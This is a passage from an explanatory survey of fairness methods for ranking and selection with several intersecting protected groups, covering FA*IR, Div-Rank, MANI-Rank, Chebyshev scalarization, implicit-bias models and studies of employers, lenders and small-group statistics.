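*Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2022) extends an earlier algorithm, FA\*IR, from one protected group to several. Someone enters a minimum proportion for each protected group, and everyone else forms one unprotected group. The algorithm compares the list with one made by rolling a weighted die, with one side per group, for each place.

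Suppose the first $n$ places include $\tau_g$ people from protected group $g$, and let $X_g$ be the number that $n$ rolls of the die would produce. With $m$ protected groups, the list passes if

$$P(X_1\le\tau_1,\ \dots,\ X_m\le\tau_m)>\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the significance level. A list fails only if the lottery would rarely treat the protected groups so badly. The algorithm applies the test to the first place, the first two, the first three and so on, which stops a list from meeting its minimums by putting all the protected candidates at the bottom.

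Take two protected groups, A and B, each with a minimum of one third, and a significance level of 0.1.

| Places so far | Protected candidates so far | Chance that the lottery gives no more | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.33 | Pass |
| 2 | None | 0.11 | Pass |
| 3 | None | 0.04 | Fail |
| 3 | One from A | 0.15 | Pass |
| 4 | One from A | 0.06 | Fail |
| 4 | Two from A | 0.14 | Pass |
| 4 | One from A, one from B | 0.26 | Pass |
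| 5 | One from A, one from B | 0.13 | Pass |
| 6 | One from A, one from B | 0.06 | Fail |

The first two places are unrestricted. The third must go to someone from A or B, and the algorithm picks between the groups at random because they are equally likely. If it picks A, the fourth place could go to either group, but the algorithm gives it to B because the lottery is more likely to produce one candidate from each group than two from A. The fifth place is unrestricted, and the sixth must go to someone from A or B.

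Zehlike and colleagues follow the most likely path rather than the one with the highest scores because they think scores from different groups aren't comparable. A black woman's score may understate her ability more than a white woman's does. But the algorithm gives every open place to the highest scorer from any group, so it still compares scores across groups for those places.

A list can pass the statistical test with a smaller proportion of protected candidates than the specified minimum. With one protected group, a minimum of 8% and a significance level of 0.1, the test accepts a list with only five protected candidates in the first 100 places. To require eight, someone would have to set the minimum at about 12%.

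### Correcting for many tests

Testing every opening stretch of the list gives a fair list many chances to fail. In the example, 9 of the 81 equally likely ways to fill four places have fewer than two protected candidates, so the lottery fails the test 11% of the time after only four places, which already exceeds the 10% maximum the developer wanted for the whole list.

The tests overlap, so the standard correction for independent tests doesn't apply. Zehlike and colleagues instead generate 10,000 rankings by lottery, count how many fail, and adjust the significance level used in each test until about 10% fail. In their corrected version of the example, the list doesn't need a protected candidate until sixth place, instead of third. Longer lists involve more tests and need a lower level for each, which weakens the rule at the top of the list.

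The table shows how much these numbers affect the shortlist of 20 when the protected groups are majority women, minority men and minority women, with equal minimums. It gives the place by which the list must include someone from any of these groups.

| Minimum for each group | Level of each test: 0.1 | Level of each test: 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2nd | 4th |
| 20% | 3rd | 6th |
| 10% | 7th | 13th |

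When majority men fill the first six places, the shortlist passes only if the minimum is 10%. Even then, the first protected candidate does not have to be a minority woman. With a minimum of 25% and a level of 0.1, at least one minority woman must appear by eighth place, but the other two protected groups could fill the first seven places.

### One protected group or several

If the protected groups are merged, the group with the highest scores can take all the required places, although the test is simpler. Zehlike and colleagues show this with COMPAS, the American arrest records, ranking defendants from lowest to highest risk. Nobody under 25 was in the top 500. A single minimum for everyone under 45 brought in more people aged 25 to 45 but still nobody under 25. Separate minimums, equal to each group's share of the data, brought in defendants under 25. They reduced NDCG by 0.035, compared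 with 0.001 for the single minimum.

On German Credit, the original top 50 already met the fairness criterion when the protected groups were merged into one, so the algorithm changed nothing. When the same people were split into five protected groups by age and gender, the algorithm re-ranked the list and all five groups gained exposure.

The choice of minimum had a large effect too. In another test on COMPAS, Zehlike and colleagues divided defendants into 12 groups by age, race and gender, and protected the three that ranked lowest: young women of colour, young white women and young men of colour. Minimums equal to the groups' shares of the data (2.8%, 1.2% and 13.4%) reduced NDCG by 0.018, while a minimum of 25% for each group reduced it by 0.181.

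The algorithm guarantees its minimums only while there are enough candidates. It must also compute in advance which combinations of candidates pass at each place, which takes several weeks for 100 places and six protected groups. The result can be reused for any list with the same settings, but an employer who changes the minimums must repeat the computation.

### Finding the disadvantaged groups from the data

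FA\*IR protects only the groups that someone names. In *Intersectional fair ranking via subgroup divergence*, Pastor and Bonchi propose Div-Rank, which searches for groups to protect. The developer lists the protected attributes, and the software checks every group that is defined by one or more attribute values and includes at least 1% of the people. Groups can overlap, so a Black woman counts as a woman, as a Black person and as a Black woman.

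A group's divergence is its average score minus everyone's average, $\Delta(g)=\bar s_g-\bar s$. The group counts as disadvantaged if this is negative and

$$\frac{|\Delta(g)|}{\sqrt{\sigma_g^2/n_g+\sigma^2/n}}>2$$

where $\sigma_g^2$ and $n_g$ are the variance and size of the group, and $\sigma^2$ and $n$ those of the whole population. This is Welch's t-test with a common rule-of-thumb cut-off. There is no target share to enter, because the method assumes that ability is equally distributed and treats any significant shortfall in average score as bias.

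Div-Rank then raises the scores of the group with the largest shortfall by that amount and lowers everyone else's slightly to keep the overall average the same. If this would push another group below the current worst average, it makes a smaller adjustment. It repeats this until no group has a significant shortfall, then sorts people by their new scores.

Among 21,791 American law students ranked by admission test score, 11 groups were disadvantaged. African American women were furthest behind, at 7.7 points below average. Women as a whole were 0.5 points below average, but white women were 0.5 above it, so raising all women's scores would have helped a group that was already ahead. Div-Rank adjusted African American women's scores first, and after that one step the shortfall for women as a whole was no longer significant.

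Pastor and Bonchi tested the method on one artificial dataset and five real ones, including entrance exam results for Indian engineering colleges and incomes from the California census. In the table, Kendall's tau measures agreement with the original order, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Data | People | Disadvantaged groups before | Worst divergence, before and after | Kendall's tau |
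|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students | 21,791 | 11 | −7.7, −0.24 | 0.88 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 14 | −0.18, −0.01 | 0.68 |
| German Credit | 999 | 2 | −0.26, −0.13 | 0.96 |
| Indian entrance exam | 384,970 | 13 | −22.0, −0.31 | 0.80 |
| California incomes | 195,665 | 12 | −35,544, −761 | 0.73 |
| Artificial | 10,000 | 97 | −5.6, −1.8 | 0.93 |

No disadvantaged groups remained in any dataset, but this means less for German Credit. The worst shortfall there was still half its original size, and it was no longer statistically significant because the dataset has only 999 people.

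Equal averages also don't give groups equal chances of ranking near the top. African Americans were 6% of the law students, and re-ranking raised their share of the first 300 places from zero to 19%. White students were 84%, and their share fell from 94% to 63%. White students were then selected at only about a quarter of the African American rate, so the list would fail a four-fifths test in the other direction. A developer who wanted proportional shares of a short list would need a different method.

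### What a minimum group size does

The 1% minimum leaves out any group of fewer than 218 law students. Pastor and Bonchi varied the minimum from 0.1% to 30% and report that no disadvantaged groups remained at any setting. But groups below the minimum aren't counted, so this result provides little evidence about them.

With a minimum group size of 10%, every ethnic minority in the law school data is too small to count, and the only disadvantaged group left is women as a whole. Div-Rank would raise all women's scores by about 0.5 points and lower all men's by about 0.4. The software would then report that no disadvantaged group remained, although white women would be 1.0 points above average and African American men 7.2 below, slightly further behind than before.

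### Twelve groups of university applicants

Mathioudakis, Barnabo and colleagues (2020), in *Intersectional Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection*, studied university admissions in an unnamed OECD country. They divided about 75,000 students into 12 groups by family income (three levels), type of school (private or public) and region (more or less developed). The average admission score, out of a maximum of 850, was over 60 points higher in the most privileged group than in the least. The attributes also interacted, as private school was associated with a much larger advantage for rich students than for poor ones.

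Their method uses a fairness weight instead of a minimum. If $k_i$ of the $n_i$ applicants in group $i$ get in, and $p$ is the overall admission rate, the algorithm chooses students to maximize

$$\text{total score of those admitted}-\lambda\sum_i\left|\frac{k_i}{n_i}-p\right|$$

Admitting one more student from a group of size $n_i$ that is below the target rate shrinks the sum by $1/n_i$, so $\lambda$ in effect gives that student a bonus of $\lambda/n_i$ points. With $\lambda$ at 1,000, a student from a group of 100 gets 10 points and a student from a group of ten gets 100. The same $\lambda$ therefore favours small groups much more strongly than large ones, whereas the size-weighted measure by Kearns and colleagues gives small groups the least weight.

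When the researchers treated all the students as applicants to one programme with a 5% admission rate, admitting the 12 groups at nearly equal rates lowered the average score of those admitted by about 10 points. At a 50% admission rate, the average fell by only about 2.5 points, because the groups' scores differ most at the top. In eight real programmes, lowering the average by one or two points was enough to remove most of the disparity. However, the data included only students who had won a place somewhere, not the roughly 45,000 unsuccessful applicants, so the gaps among all applicants may be wider.

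Some groups had almost no applicants to the most selective programmes. A group with one applicant has an admission rate of either 0% or 100%, so the researchers ignored groups with fewer than three applicants. This sensibly keeps one person from dominating the result, but the method then does nothing for the groups with the fewest applicants.

Mathioudakis and colleagues suggest that a policymaker decide how many points of average score to give up and then use the weight that lowers the average by that amount. The policymaker thus limits the loss in quality, and that limit determines how much disparity remains.

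### One limit for every gap

MANI-Rank, the method for merging several people's rankings, uses a single limit, $\Delta$, on all its pairwise gaps. Cachel and colleagues chose a single limit because even a few attributes create many groups, and someone would otherwise have to set a limit for each. They also allow separate limits for gender, ethnicity and their intersection, or for chosen combinations of attributes.

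Their exact algorithm, Fair-Kemeny, looks for the ranking that overrides the fewest of the rankers' preferences between pairs of candidates while keeping every gap within $\Delta$. This problem is computationally hard for long lists, so they also provide a faster repair procedure:

1. Merge the rankings without regard to fairness, for example by giving candidates a point for each person ranked below them.
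2. Find the attribute with the widest gap, treating the intersection as another attribute, and identify its best-placed and worst-placed groups.
3. Take the lowest-ranked member of the best-placed group who is above someone in the worst-placed group, and swap them with the highest-ranked such person.
4. Repeat until every gap is at most $\Delta$.

The procedure's first swap on the shortlist of 20 exchanges the majority man in sixth place with the minority woman in 17th. The intersectional gap falls from 1.00 to 0.70, the gender gap from 0.70 to 0.47 and the ethnicity gap from 0.80 to 0.58. But the same 20 people are on the list, so the impact ratio is still 0.67. The procedure would have to run on all 100 applicants to change who makes the shortlist.

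MANI-Rank has no minimum group size, which protects very small groups but also restricts them. Suppose one of the 100 applicants is the only member of an intersectional group, and the other groups all have pairwise scores of about 0.5. With $\Delta$ at 0.1, that applicant must rank between about 41st and 60th, even if every ranker put them first. FA\*IR would not impose this limit, because it sets minimums but no maximums.

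### Compared with a penalty in training

Re-ranking and a fairness term in training need different information and offer different guarantees.

| Method | Numbers someone enters | Group membership needed when ranking | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-group FA\*IR | Proportion for each group, significance level, list length | Yes | Every opening stretch passes the test, if enough candidates exist |
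| Div-Rank | Minimum group size, significance cut-off | Yes | The lowest average among the groups it checks never falls, but significant gaps can remain |
| University admissions method | Fairness weight, minimum group size | Yes | No fixed limit on disparity |
| MANI-Rank | $\Delta$ | Yes | Every pairwise gap is at most $\Delta$ |
| Penalty in training | Fairness weight | Only if the model uses it as an input | No limit on disparity for new applicants |

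FA\*IR and MANI-Rank can enforce a limit on each new list if the employer can lawfully use applicants' gender or ethnicity when ranking them. An employer who can't may have to rely on training instead, and accept that the result could miss the threshold.

Re-ranking with FA\*IR doesn't correct a model's errors within a group, because it keeps each group's members in the order of their original scores. If the model underrates minority women who took a career break, a minimum for minority women will mostly promote those who did not take one. A fairness term in training can sometimes correct the scores themselves, as Fair-PG-Rank did when it learned to rely less on a corrupted feature.

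The two approaches also give the decision to different people. The developer normally sets a fairness weight before training, and the employer who later uses the ranker may never see it. Re-ranking happens after training, so an employer could set a different minimum for each vacancy. Zehlike and colleagues expect minimum proportions to come from laws or voluntary commitments, and suggest using a group's share of the population if there are none. They give no comparable source for the significance level and use 0.1 in their experiments. An employer could therefore adopt a publicly agreed minimum of 25% and still weaken it considerably by lowering the significance level.

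## What a stricter threshold does to ranking quality

An employer who accepts less disparity usually gets a shortlist with somewhat lower scores. The size of the drop depends on the applicants, so the same threshold can barely change scores for one vacancy and lower them considerably for another.

A developer can cap disparity with a fairness threshold $\tau$ or put a price on it with a fairness weight $\lambda$. If $L(\theta)$ is the ranking loss of a ranker with parameters $\theta$, for example one minus its NDCG, and $D(\theta)$ is its disparity, the two training problems are

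$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta)\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ D(\theta)\le\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_\theta\; L(\theta)+\lambda D(\theta)$$

For an impact ratio of at least 0.8, $D$ could be one minus the ratio, and $\tau$ would be 0.2.

The Lagrangian connects the two forms by turning the limit into a price:

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,(D(\theta)-\tau)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda\tau$ is constant, so minimizing the Lagrangian is the same as minimizing the weighted form. If a ranker minimizes the weighted form for some positive weight, no ranker with equal or lower disparity can have less ranking loss, because that ranker would then have a lower weighted sum. Every weighted solution is therefore also the best ranker when the threshold equals its own disparity. But Mahapatra, Dong and Momma (2023) point out in *Querywise Fair Learning to Rank through Multi-Objective Optimization* that the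 reverse can fail, because for some thresholds no weight produces the best ranker.

### One swap on a list of twenty

The shortlist of 20, split 6, 5, 5 and 4 between four equal groups of applicants, has an impact ratio of 0.67, the highest possible for an unequal split. Any unequal split gives at least one group six or more places, which leaves at most 14 for the other three, so at least one of them has four or fewer. Thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95 therefore all require the same split, with five people from each group.

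This takes one swap, in which the highest-scoring minority woman outside the list replaces the lowest-scoring majority man on it. If quality means the total score of the people on the list, the swap lowers it by the gap between their two scores. When majority men hold the top six ranks, the man who leaves ranks sixth of 100 applicants and the woman who replaces him ranks 21st at best, so the gap could be large. If he had ranked 20th and she 21st, the swap would barely lower quality.

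Intermediate thresholds start to matter on longer lists. Suppose an employer shortlists 200 of 1,000 applicants, 250 from each group, and the split is 60, 50, 50 and 40. The ratio is again 0.67. Each further swap of a majority man for a minority woman loses more points than the last, because each man removed has a higher score than the previous one and each woman added has a lower score. In the table, the first swap loses 0.01 points, the second 0.02, and so on.

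| Lowest acceptable ratio | Majority men | Minority women | Swaps | Total score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 58 | 42 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 57 | 43 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 45 | 5 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 52 | 48 | 8 | 0.36 |
| 1.00 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 0.55 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to full equality reduces ranking quality almost three times as much as reaching 0.80 does. The loss follows a convex curve, which starts nearly flat and gets steeper.

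The fairness weight sets a penalty for each percentage point of disparity in this list. Each swap narrows the gap in selection rates between majority men and minority women by 0.8 points. With a weight of 0.07 per point, a swap reduces the penalty by 0.056, so training would make the first five swaps, which each lower ranking quality by less than that, and stop at a ratio of 0.82. For a vacancy where the losses in quality rise twice as fast (0.02, 0.04, 0.06), the same weight would lead to only two swaps and a ratio of 0.72. An employer with a threshold of 0.8 would accept the first list and reject the second, although the developer used the same weight for both.

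### Thresholds that no weight can reach

On a convex curve, some weight leads to every point, or very nearly. On other curves, a weighted sum can skip the ranker an employer wants. Take three rankers:

| Ranker | Ranking loss | Disparity | Weighted sum, λ = 0.2 | Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | Larger of loss and disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.235 | 0.16 |
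| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For an employer with a threshold of 0.15, B is the best choice. But the weighted sum picks A for every weight below one third and C for every weight above it. A finer search over weights would not help. (Tossing a coin between A and C for each vacancy would average 0.15 on both measures, slightly better than B on paper, but half the vacancies would still get A's disparity of 0.30.)

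The last column picks B. It is an instance of Chebyshev scalarization, which minimizes the larger of the two terms instead of their sum:

$$\min_\theta\;\max\{\lambda D(\theta),\ L(\theta)\}$$

In its simplest form, each training step works on whichever term is currently larger, so the two terms usually end up about equal, with $D=L/\lambda$. Since the ranking loss is at most 1, disparity is at most $1/\lambda$, provided the data allow a disparity that low. A developer can therefore use the threshold to choose the weight before training, which a weighted sum does not allow. The bound is loose, though. A weight of 10 guarantees a disparity of at most 0.1, but if the ranking loss is 0.4, disparity will be about 0.04 and the ranker will have lost more quality than the threshold required. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the true minimum, and it covers the training lists, not future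 applicants.

Mahapatra and colleagues, in research at Amazon, also developed a querywise version. If $D_q$ and $L_q$ are the disparity and ranking loss for one search or vacancy $q$, it minimizes

$$\frac1N\sum_{q=1}^{N}\max\{\lambda D_q,\ L_q\}$$

The ordinary version balances the averages over all $N$ lists, so the averages can be balanced even when one list is very unequal. The querywise version is meant to balance every list individually.

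The experiments compared these methods with the weighted sum on German Credit, a web-search dataset and a shopping dataset. Each dataset had two groups, defined by loan purpose, page length and product price respectively. The goal in each test was the best ranking quality among rankers that kept disparity under a limit on 95% or 99% of lists.

Under strict limits, most of the ordinary Chebyshev methods gave clearly better rankings than the weighted sum on German Credit and the shopping data. Under looser limits the weighted sum overtook them. The querywise methods did worse than the ordinary ones under strict limits, probably because no single ranker can strike the same balance on every list. They did best under moderate limits, where ranking quality even rose above that of a ranker trained on relevance alone:

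| Data | Relevance only | Weighted sum | Best querywise method |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.598 | 0.604 | 0.611 |
| Web search | 0.639 | 0.695 | 0.697 |
| Shopping | 0.920 | 0.928 | 0.938 |

Mahapatra and colleagues attribute the gain to learning two tasks together, which can stop a model from fitting noise in the data. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the relevance-only ranker barely improved during training on the web-search data, so almost any method would have beaten it. The fair methods were also run with a grid of weights, and their best result could be picked on the test lists, while the relevance-only ranker had no weight to vary. A moderate fairness limit probably did little or no harm to ranking quality on these datasets, but it is much less clear whether it helped.

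None of the measured trade-off curves was convex, which Mahapatra and colleagues take as confirmation that a weighted sum must miss part of the curve. But the curves plot the disparity that 95% or 99% of lists stay under, whereas training penalized average disparity. Changing the measure can change a curve's shape, so some of the non-convexity may come from the measure used in testing.

### More than two groups

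Intersectional groups add to the number of goals to balance, making more than two. *APFEx* (Mondal, Ansari and Das, 2025) proposes a training method for classifiers that forms a group from every combination of protected attributes. Its fairness loss is the gap in either selection rates or true positive rates (the share of suitable people the model accepts), averaged over all pairs of groups. The weight $\lambda$ multiplies the prediction loss, so a higher $\lambda$ means less emphasis on fairness, the opposite of the usual convention.

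APFEx switches between three ways of choosing the next training step:

- When the goals are compatible, it looks for a step that improves all of them at once. It blends the slopes of the separate losses into the shortest possible combined slope and moves against it.
- When one goal is falling behind, it gives that goal more weight. If prediction loss has just dropped by 10% and the fairness loss by 2%, and the setting for how fast weights adapt is 10, the next weights are 31% and 69%.
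- When progress stalls, it draws random weights, in case the model is stuck near a poor compromise.

Mondal and colleagues report fewer fairness violations with competitive accuracy on four datasets. They also prove that the method approaches a point where no small change to the model improves every goal, and that taking four times as many training steps halves the error bound. But many points meet that condition, including very unequal ones, and the proof doesn't establish which one training will reach. An employer with a fairness threshold would still have to train several models and check each one.

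Averaging over pairs also understates the exclusion of a single group. With 16 groups there are 120 pairs. If 15 groups have the same selection rate and one is 30 points behind, only 15 pairs show a gap, and the average is under four points. Chebyshev scalarization would better suit an employer who cares about the worst-off group, since it could minimize the largest value among the ranking loss and all the group gaps. Nobody seems to have tested this on ranked lists with intersectional groups, and the noise in small groups would make the largest gap an unstable target.

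### Measured curves and assumed stakeholders

Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, measured trade-off curves for classifiers on four datasets. Their training loss subtracts $\lambda R$ from the prediction error, where $R$ is a weighted mix of up to eight fairness ratios, and a ratio of 1 means parity. On census data, accuracy started at 84.9% and stayed fairly stable at low values of $\lambda$, then fell more noticeably. On MEPS, the American medical survey, accuracy started at 86.6% and rose slightly at first. Both curves resemble the table for the list of 200. On German Credit, which has only 1,000 records, accuracy varied erratically as $\lambda$ changed, so a value chosen from that curve would partly reflect noise.

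The main case study uses COMPAS, a dataset of American arrest records, and imagines three stakeholders. Public safety advocates want similar predictions for Black and white defendants who have similar records and went on to reoffend. Civil rights organizations want equal average predictions for the two groups. Social workers want equal averages among those who reoffended. For each stakeholder, the researchers considered only settings that kept accuracy within five percentage points of a model with no fairness term, then chose the one with the best value of that stakeholder's preferred ratio.

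| Assumed stakeholder | λ | Preferred ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0 | 0.55–0.73, depending on the ratio | 96.6% |
| Public safety advocates | 1 | 0.83 | 94.3% |
| Civil rights organizations | 3 | 0.95 | 96.1% |
| Social workers | 3 | 0.96 | 93.0% |

A weight of 3 lowered accuracy by half a point with one ratio and by 3.7 points with another. A weight of 1 lowered accuracy by more than half a point and produced less parity than the weight of 3 did with the first ratio.

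A compromise between public safety advocates and civil rights organizations, with equal weight on each ratio and $\lambda$ at 3, gave ratios of 0.70 and 0.92 and an accuracy of 95.7%. If both groups insisted on 0.8, the public safety ratio would fall short. Shifting 90% of the weight to that ratio raised it only to 0.76, below the 0.83 that the advocates got on their own with a much smaller weight, and accuracy was lower as well. Training evidently did not find the best attainable trade-off at every setting. The two groups' goals conflicted less on MEPS, where an equal split with $\lambda$ at 2 gave ratios of 0.81 and 0.93 and reduced accuracy by about 1.5 points.

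Rahman and colleagues inferred these preferences from published literature and call them hypothetical, so the settings are not evidence of what real civil rights groups or social workers would accept. "Intersectional" in their framework refers to the view that group differences reflect systemic injustice. Each dataset has one protected attribute with two values, so no model had to be fair to an intersectional group such as Black women. The 97% accuracy on COMPAS is suspiciously high. Models that predict reoffending from these records usually get about two thirds of cases right, which suggests that one of the inputs revealed the outcome.

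The five-point tolerance served as a threshold, like the limit on lost points in the university admissions study by Mathioudakis and colleagues. Rahman and colleagues give no reason for choosing five points rather than two or ten.

### When the yardstick is biased

All these losses in ranking quality are measured on the assumption that the recorded scores or labels are right. If they understate some people's ability, a stricter threshold can improve the ranking even when its measured quality falls.

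*Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi, 2022) models implicit bias by multiplying each person's true value by a bias factor for every disadvantaged group they belong to. If the factors for two groups are 0.9 and 0.8, someone in both has a combined factor of 0.72. Suppose a minority woman's true value is 0.80 and a majority man's is 0.70. Her recorded score is 0.58, while his is still 0.70. Replacing him with her lowers the list's recorded total by 0.12 but raises its true total by 0.10. NDCG computed from the recorded scores would therefore be lower for the better list.

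They then ask which minimums recover the most true value. Take 1,200 applicants, 300 in each of the four groups, with true values spread evenly from 0 to 1 in every group. An employer selects 600, with a bias so extreme that even the weakest majority man seems better than almost anyone else. Their model then gives these results:

| Minimums | Majority men | Majority women | Minority men | Minority women | Share of best possible true value |
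|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 83% |
| 200 women and 200 minority applicants | 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89% |
| 300 women and 300 minority applicants | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 67% |
| 150 from each intersectional group | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 100% |

Single-attribute minimums can recover at most eight ninths of the value in this case. Setting them at exact parity is worse than having none, because the employer can meet both minimums with minority women alone and keep every majority man, which is another example of fairness gerrymandering. Proportional minimums for intersectional groups recover nearly all of the value when there are many applicants, and an employer can set them without knowing how strong the bias is.

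The extreme case exaggerates the practical difference. With factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the loss that Mehrotra and colleagues can prove for single-attribute minimums is less than one part in a million, although the actual loss may be larger. More importantly, they assume that true value has the same distribution in every group. If unequal schooling has left one group with fewer of the skills a job needs, proportional minimums will reduce actual performance somewhat, and an employer would have to defend the minimums on other grounds.

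Researchers disagree about how often the trade-off between fairness and ranking quality is real. Some argue that it arises because qualifications differ between groups, while others argue that it comes from labels biased against the disadvantaged group. Both would produce a measured loss when the threshold tightens, so a trade-off curve can't show which is the cause. Evidence from outside the training data would help, such as the later performance of people whom a fairness rule moved up the ranking, as long as the supervisors judging them did not share the bias in the labels.

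### What employers do with a fairer list

A ranker can meet a fairness threshold without changing who gets hired. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, asked 1,079 online workers to act as employers. Each saw three lists of ten candidates from the freelancing site TaskRabbit and picked four from each list, for shopping, event staffing or help with moving house. Three candidates in each list were women. The site's own order mostly put them in the bottom half, while a fair re-ranking put them second, fourth and sixth.

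Re-ranking raised women's share of all picks for moving jobs from 23% to 29%, close to their 30% share of the candidates. This raised the impact ratio for women from 0.71 to 0.93, above a threshold of 0.8. Their share of first choices rose more, from 10% to 28%.

Re-ranking had very little effect, well below the average, in one set of candidates where the men had completed far more jobs on the site than the women. Women's share of the picks for moving jobs rose only from 16.5% to 18.4%, and the impact ratio from 0.46 to 0.53. Sühr and colleagues also swapped the genders on the same profiles, so that three men had completed fewer jobs. The same re-ranking then raised the men's share from 15% to 23%. Experience alone can't explain that difference, and it looks as if employers were more willing to overlook a man's inexperience for moving jobs. However, this comparison was exploratory, and across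 the whole experiment the researchers found no significant difference in how much re-ranking helped each sex.

Some participants had their own fairness rules. In a sample of 100 detailed written answers, about 12% described trying to pick equal numbers of men and women, and 35% wanted to treat similar candidates alike regardless of gender. A few deliberately favoured one sex for one job and made up for it in the next. When employers were already choosing women at about the same rate as men, re-ranking made little difference. The effect of a stricter threshold therefore depends partly on how employers choose from the list, so developers have to measure hires as well as rankings to know the final impact ratio.

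These participants were not professional recruiters. The study varied only gender and gave every candidate a common white name, so it can't show whether minority women would gain as much from re-ranking as majority women.

### Costs that arrive later

A trade-off curve describes one set of applicants at one moment, but decisions change who applies next time. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) simulates this effect in lending. A lender sets a minimum credit score for each group. Borrowers who repay gain points, borrowers who default lose 150, and rejected applicants lose 50. The lender then applies the same minimum scores to the changed population.

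In the main simulation, a default costs the lender five times what a repaid loan earns, so the lender breaks even on applicants with an 83% chance of repaying. Accepting someone slightly less likely to repay costs the lender almost nothing at first. If that person repays, which is still likely, they return with a higher score and are a more profitable customer. A slightly fairer policy can therefore leave both the lender and the disadvantaged group better off in the next round, even though it looked less profitable on the original data.

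The simulation used American credit data on white and Black applicants, and measured fairness by the rejection rate of the worse-off group. If repayment added 37.5 points, every fairness weight below about 0.09 was a mistake, because some higher weight was at least as good for both sides and better for one. This cutoff was 0.19 with 75 points and 0.27 with 150. At these three weights, the minimum score for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 620, 580 and 550 respectively, while the minimum for white applicants stayed the same.

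The result depends heavily on the definition of fairness. When the aim was to equalize rejection rates, the policy also raised the minimum score for white applicants, to about 700 at a fairness weight near 0.4. White applicants were 88% of the population, and turning away reliable borrowers among them cost the lender more than the new Black borrowers brought in. Under this definition, the lender's later losses were lowest with no fairness weight.

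Valdrighi and colleagues also found that accuracy can improve because people are worse off. They simulated a world where scores never rise and each default lowers a score by 150 points. Extra loans to Black applicants led to defaults, which lowered their scores, and the model rejected more of them the next time. These rejections were now correct, so accuracy went up, and a developer who monitored only accuracy would mistake this for progress.

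The analysis covers two groups and a single round of change, and it is harder to apply to a shortlist than to bank lending. The favourable result relies on accepting more people from one group without rejecting anyone from another. A lender can do that by making more loans, but an employer with 20 interview places can't add a minority woman to the list without displacing someone else. Hiring is therefore closer to the case where the benefit disappeared, unless the employer adds places or the interview helps her future prospects more than losing it harms those of the person she displaces.

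## Small groups, chance and thresholds that do not transfer

The shortlist of 20 fails a threshold of 0.8 because it has six majority men and only four minority women. An unbiased ranker could also produce this split. Suppose the employer instead drew 20 of the 100 applicants by lottery.

### A shortlist drawn by lottery

For gender alone, the draw contains 50 men and 50 women. A list with 11 of one and nine of the other has an impact ratio of 0.82, but 12 and eight gives 0.67. The lottery therefore meets the threshold only if it picks nine, ten or 11 women, and the chance of that is

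$$\frac{\binom{50}{10}^2+2\binom{50}{9}\binom{50}{11}}{\binom{100}{20}}\approx 0.55$$

where $\binom{50}{9}$ is the number of ways to choose nine people from 50. The chance is the same for ethnicity, and about 30% of lotteries pass on both. With four intersectional groups of 25, only a split of 5, 5, 5 and 5 passes:

$$\frac{\binom{25}{5}^4}{\binom{100}{20}}\approx 0.015$$

An employer who chose applicants by lottery, giving each the same chance, would fail about 98.5% of the time. The ranker's shortlist is more even than most such lotteries, about 79% of which would have an impact ratio below 0.67.

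The picture changes completely for longer lists. The table keeps four equal groups and selects one applicant in five.

| Places | Applicants | Lotteries with a ratio of at least 0.8 | Ratio that 95% of lotteries reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 1.5% | 0.14 |
| 200 | 1,000 | About 40% | About 0.62 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | Over 99.9% | About 0.86 |

A threshold of 0.8 mostly flags differences due to chance when there are 20 places. With 2,000 places, a ratio of 0.82 would pass, even though fewer than one lottery in 100 would be that uneven.

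### The worst of many comparisons

Small counts are part of the problem. In a group of 25, selecting one person more or fewer changes the selection rate by four percentage points. The number of groups also matters, because the impact ratio compares the lowest selection rate with the highest, and chance produces more extreme rates at both ends when there are more groups.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six common ways of summarising gaps between groups, including the largest difference and the largest ratio. In simulations, all six overstated the true disparity on average. With 5,000 people divided evenly into groups, the overstatement grew as the number of groups rose from five to 150. A model could therefore look less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even if the true disparities were the same.

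Chance alone can produce large gaps in measured accuracy between small groups. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time for each of 100 groups, and an auditor tests it on 50 people from each. The lowest observed accuracy will typically be about 65% and the highest about 93%, a ratio of 0.70.

Lum and colleagues propose measuring the variance between groups and subtracting what chance contributes. If $r_g$ is the observed rate in group $g$, $\bar r$ the average rate, $K$ the number of groups and $\sigma_g$ the standard error of each rate, the corrected estimate is

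$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_g (r_g-\bar r)^2-\frac1K\sum_g\sigma_g^2$$

The shortlist selection rates of 24%, 20%, 20% and 16% have a variance of about 11 squared percentage points. Chance alone would produce about 64, so the corrected estimate is negative and is treated as zero.

Auditors often put an interval around this estimate by resampling their data many times and seeing how much the result varies, but resampling adds noise of its own. In simulations where all groups were equal, the resulting 95% intervals never contained the true value, even with the correction above. With a second correction, over 99% of them did. On census data, the ordinary intervals indicated that a classifier's true positive rate differed by race and by age, but the intervals with both corrections were consistent with no difference.

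But a variance doesn't show which group is behind, and a developer can't convert it into an impact ratio. It is more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether minority women have grounds for complaint.

### The intersectionality problem

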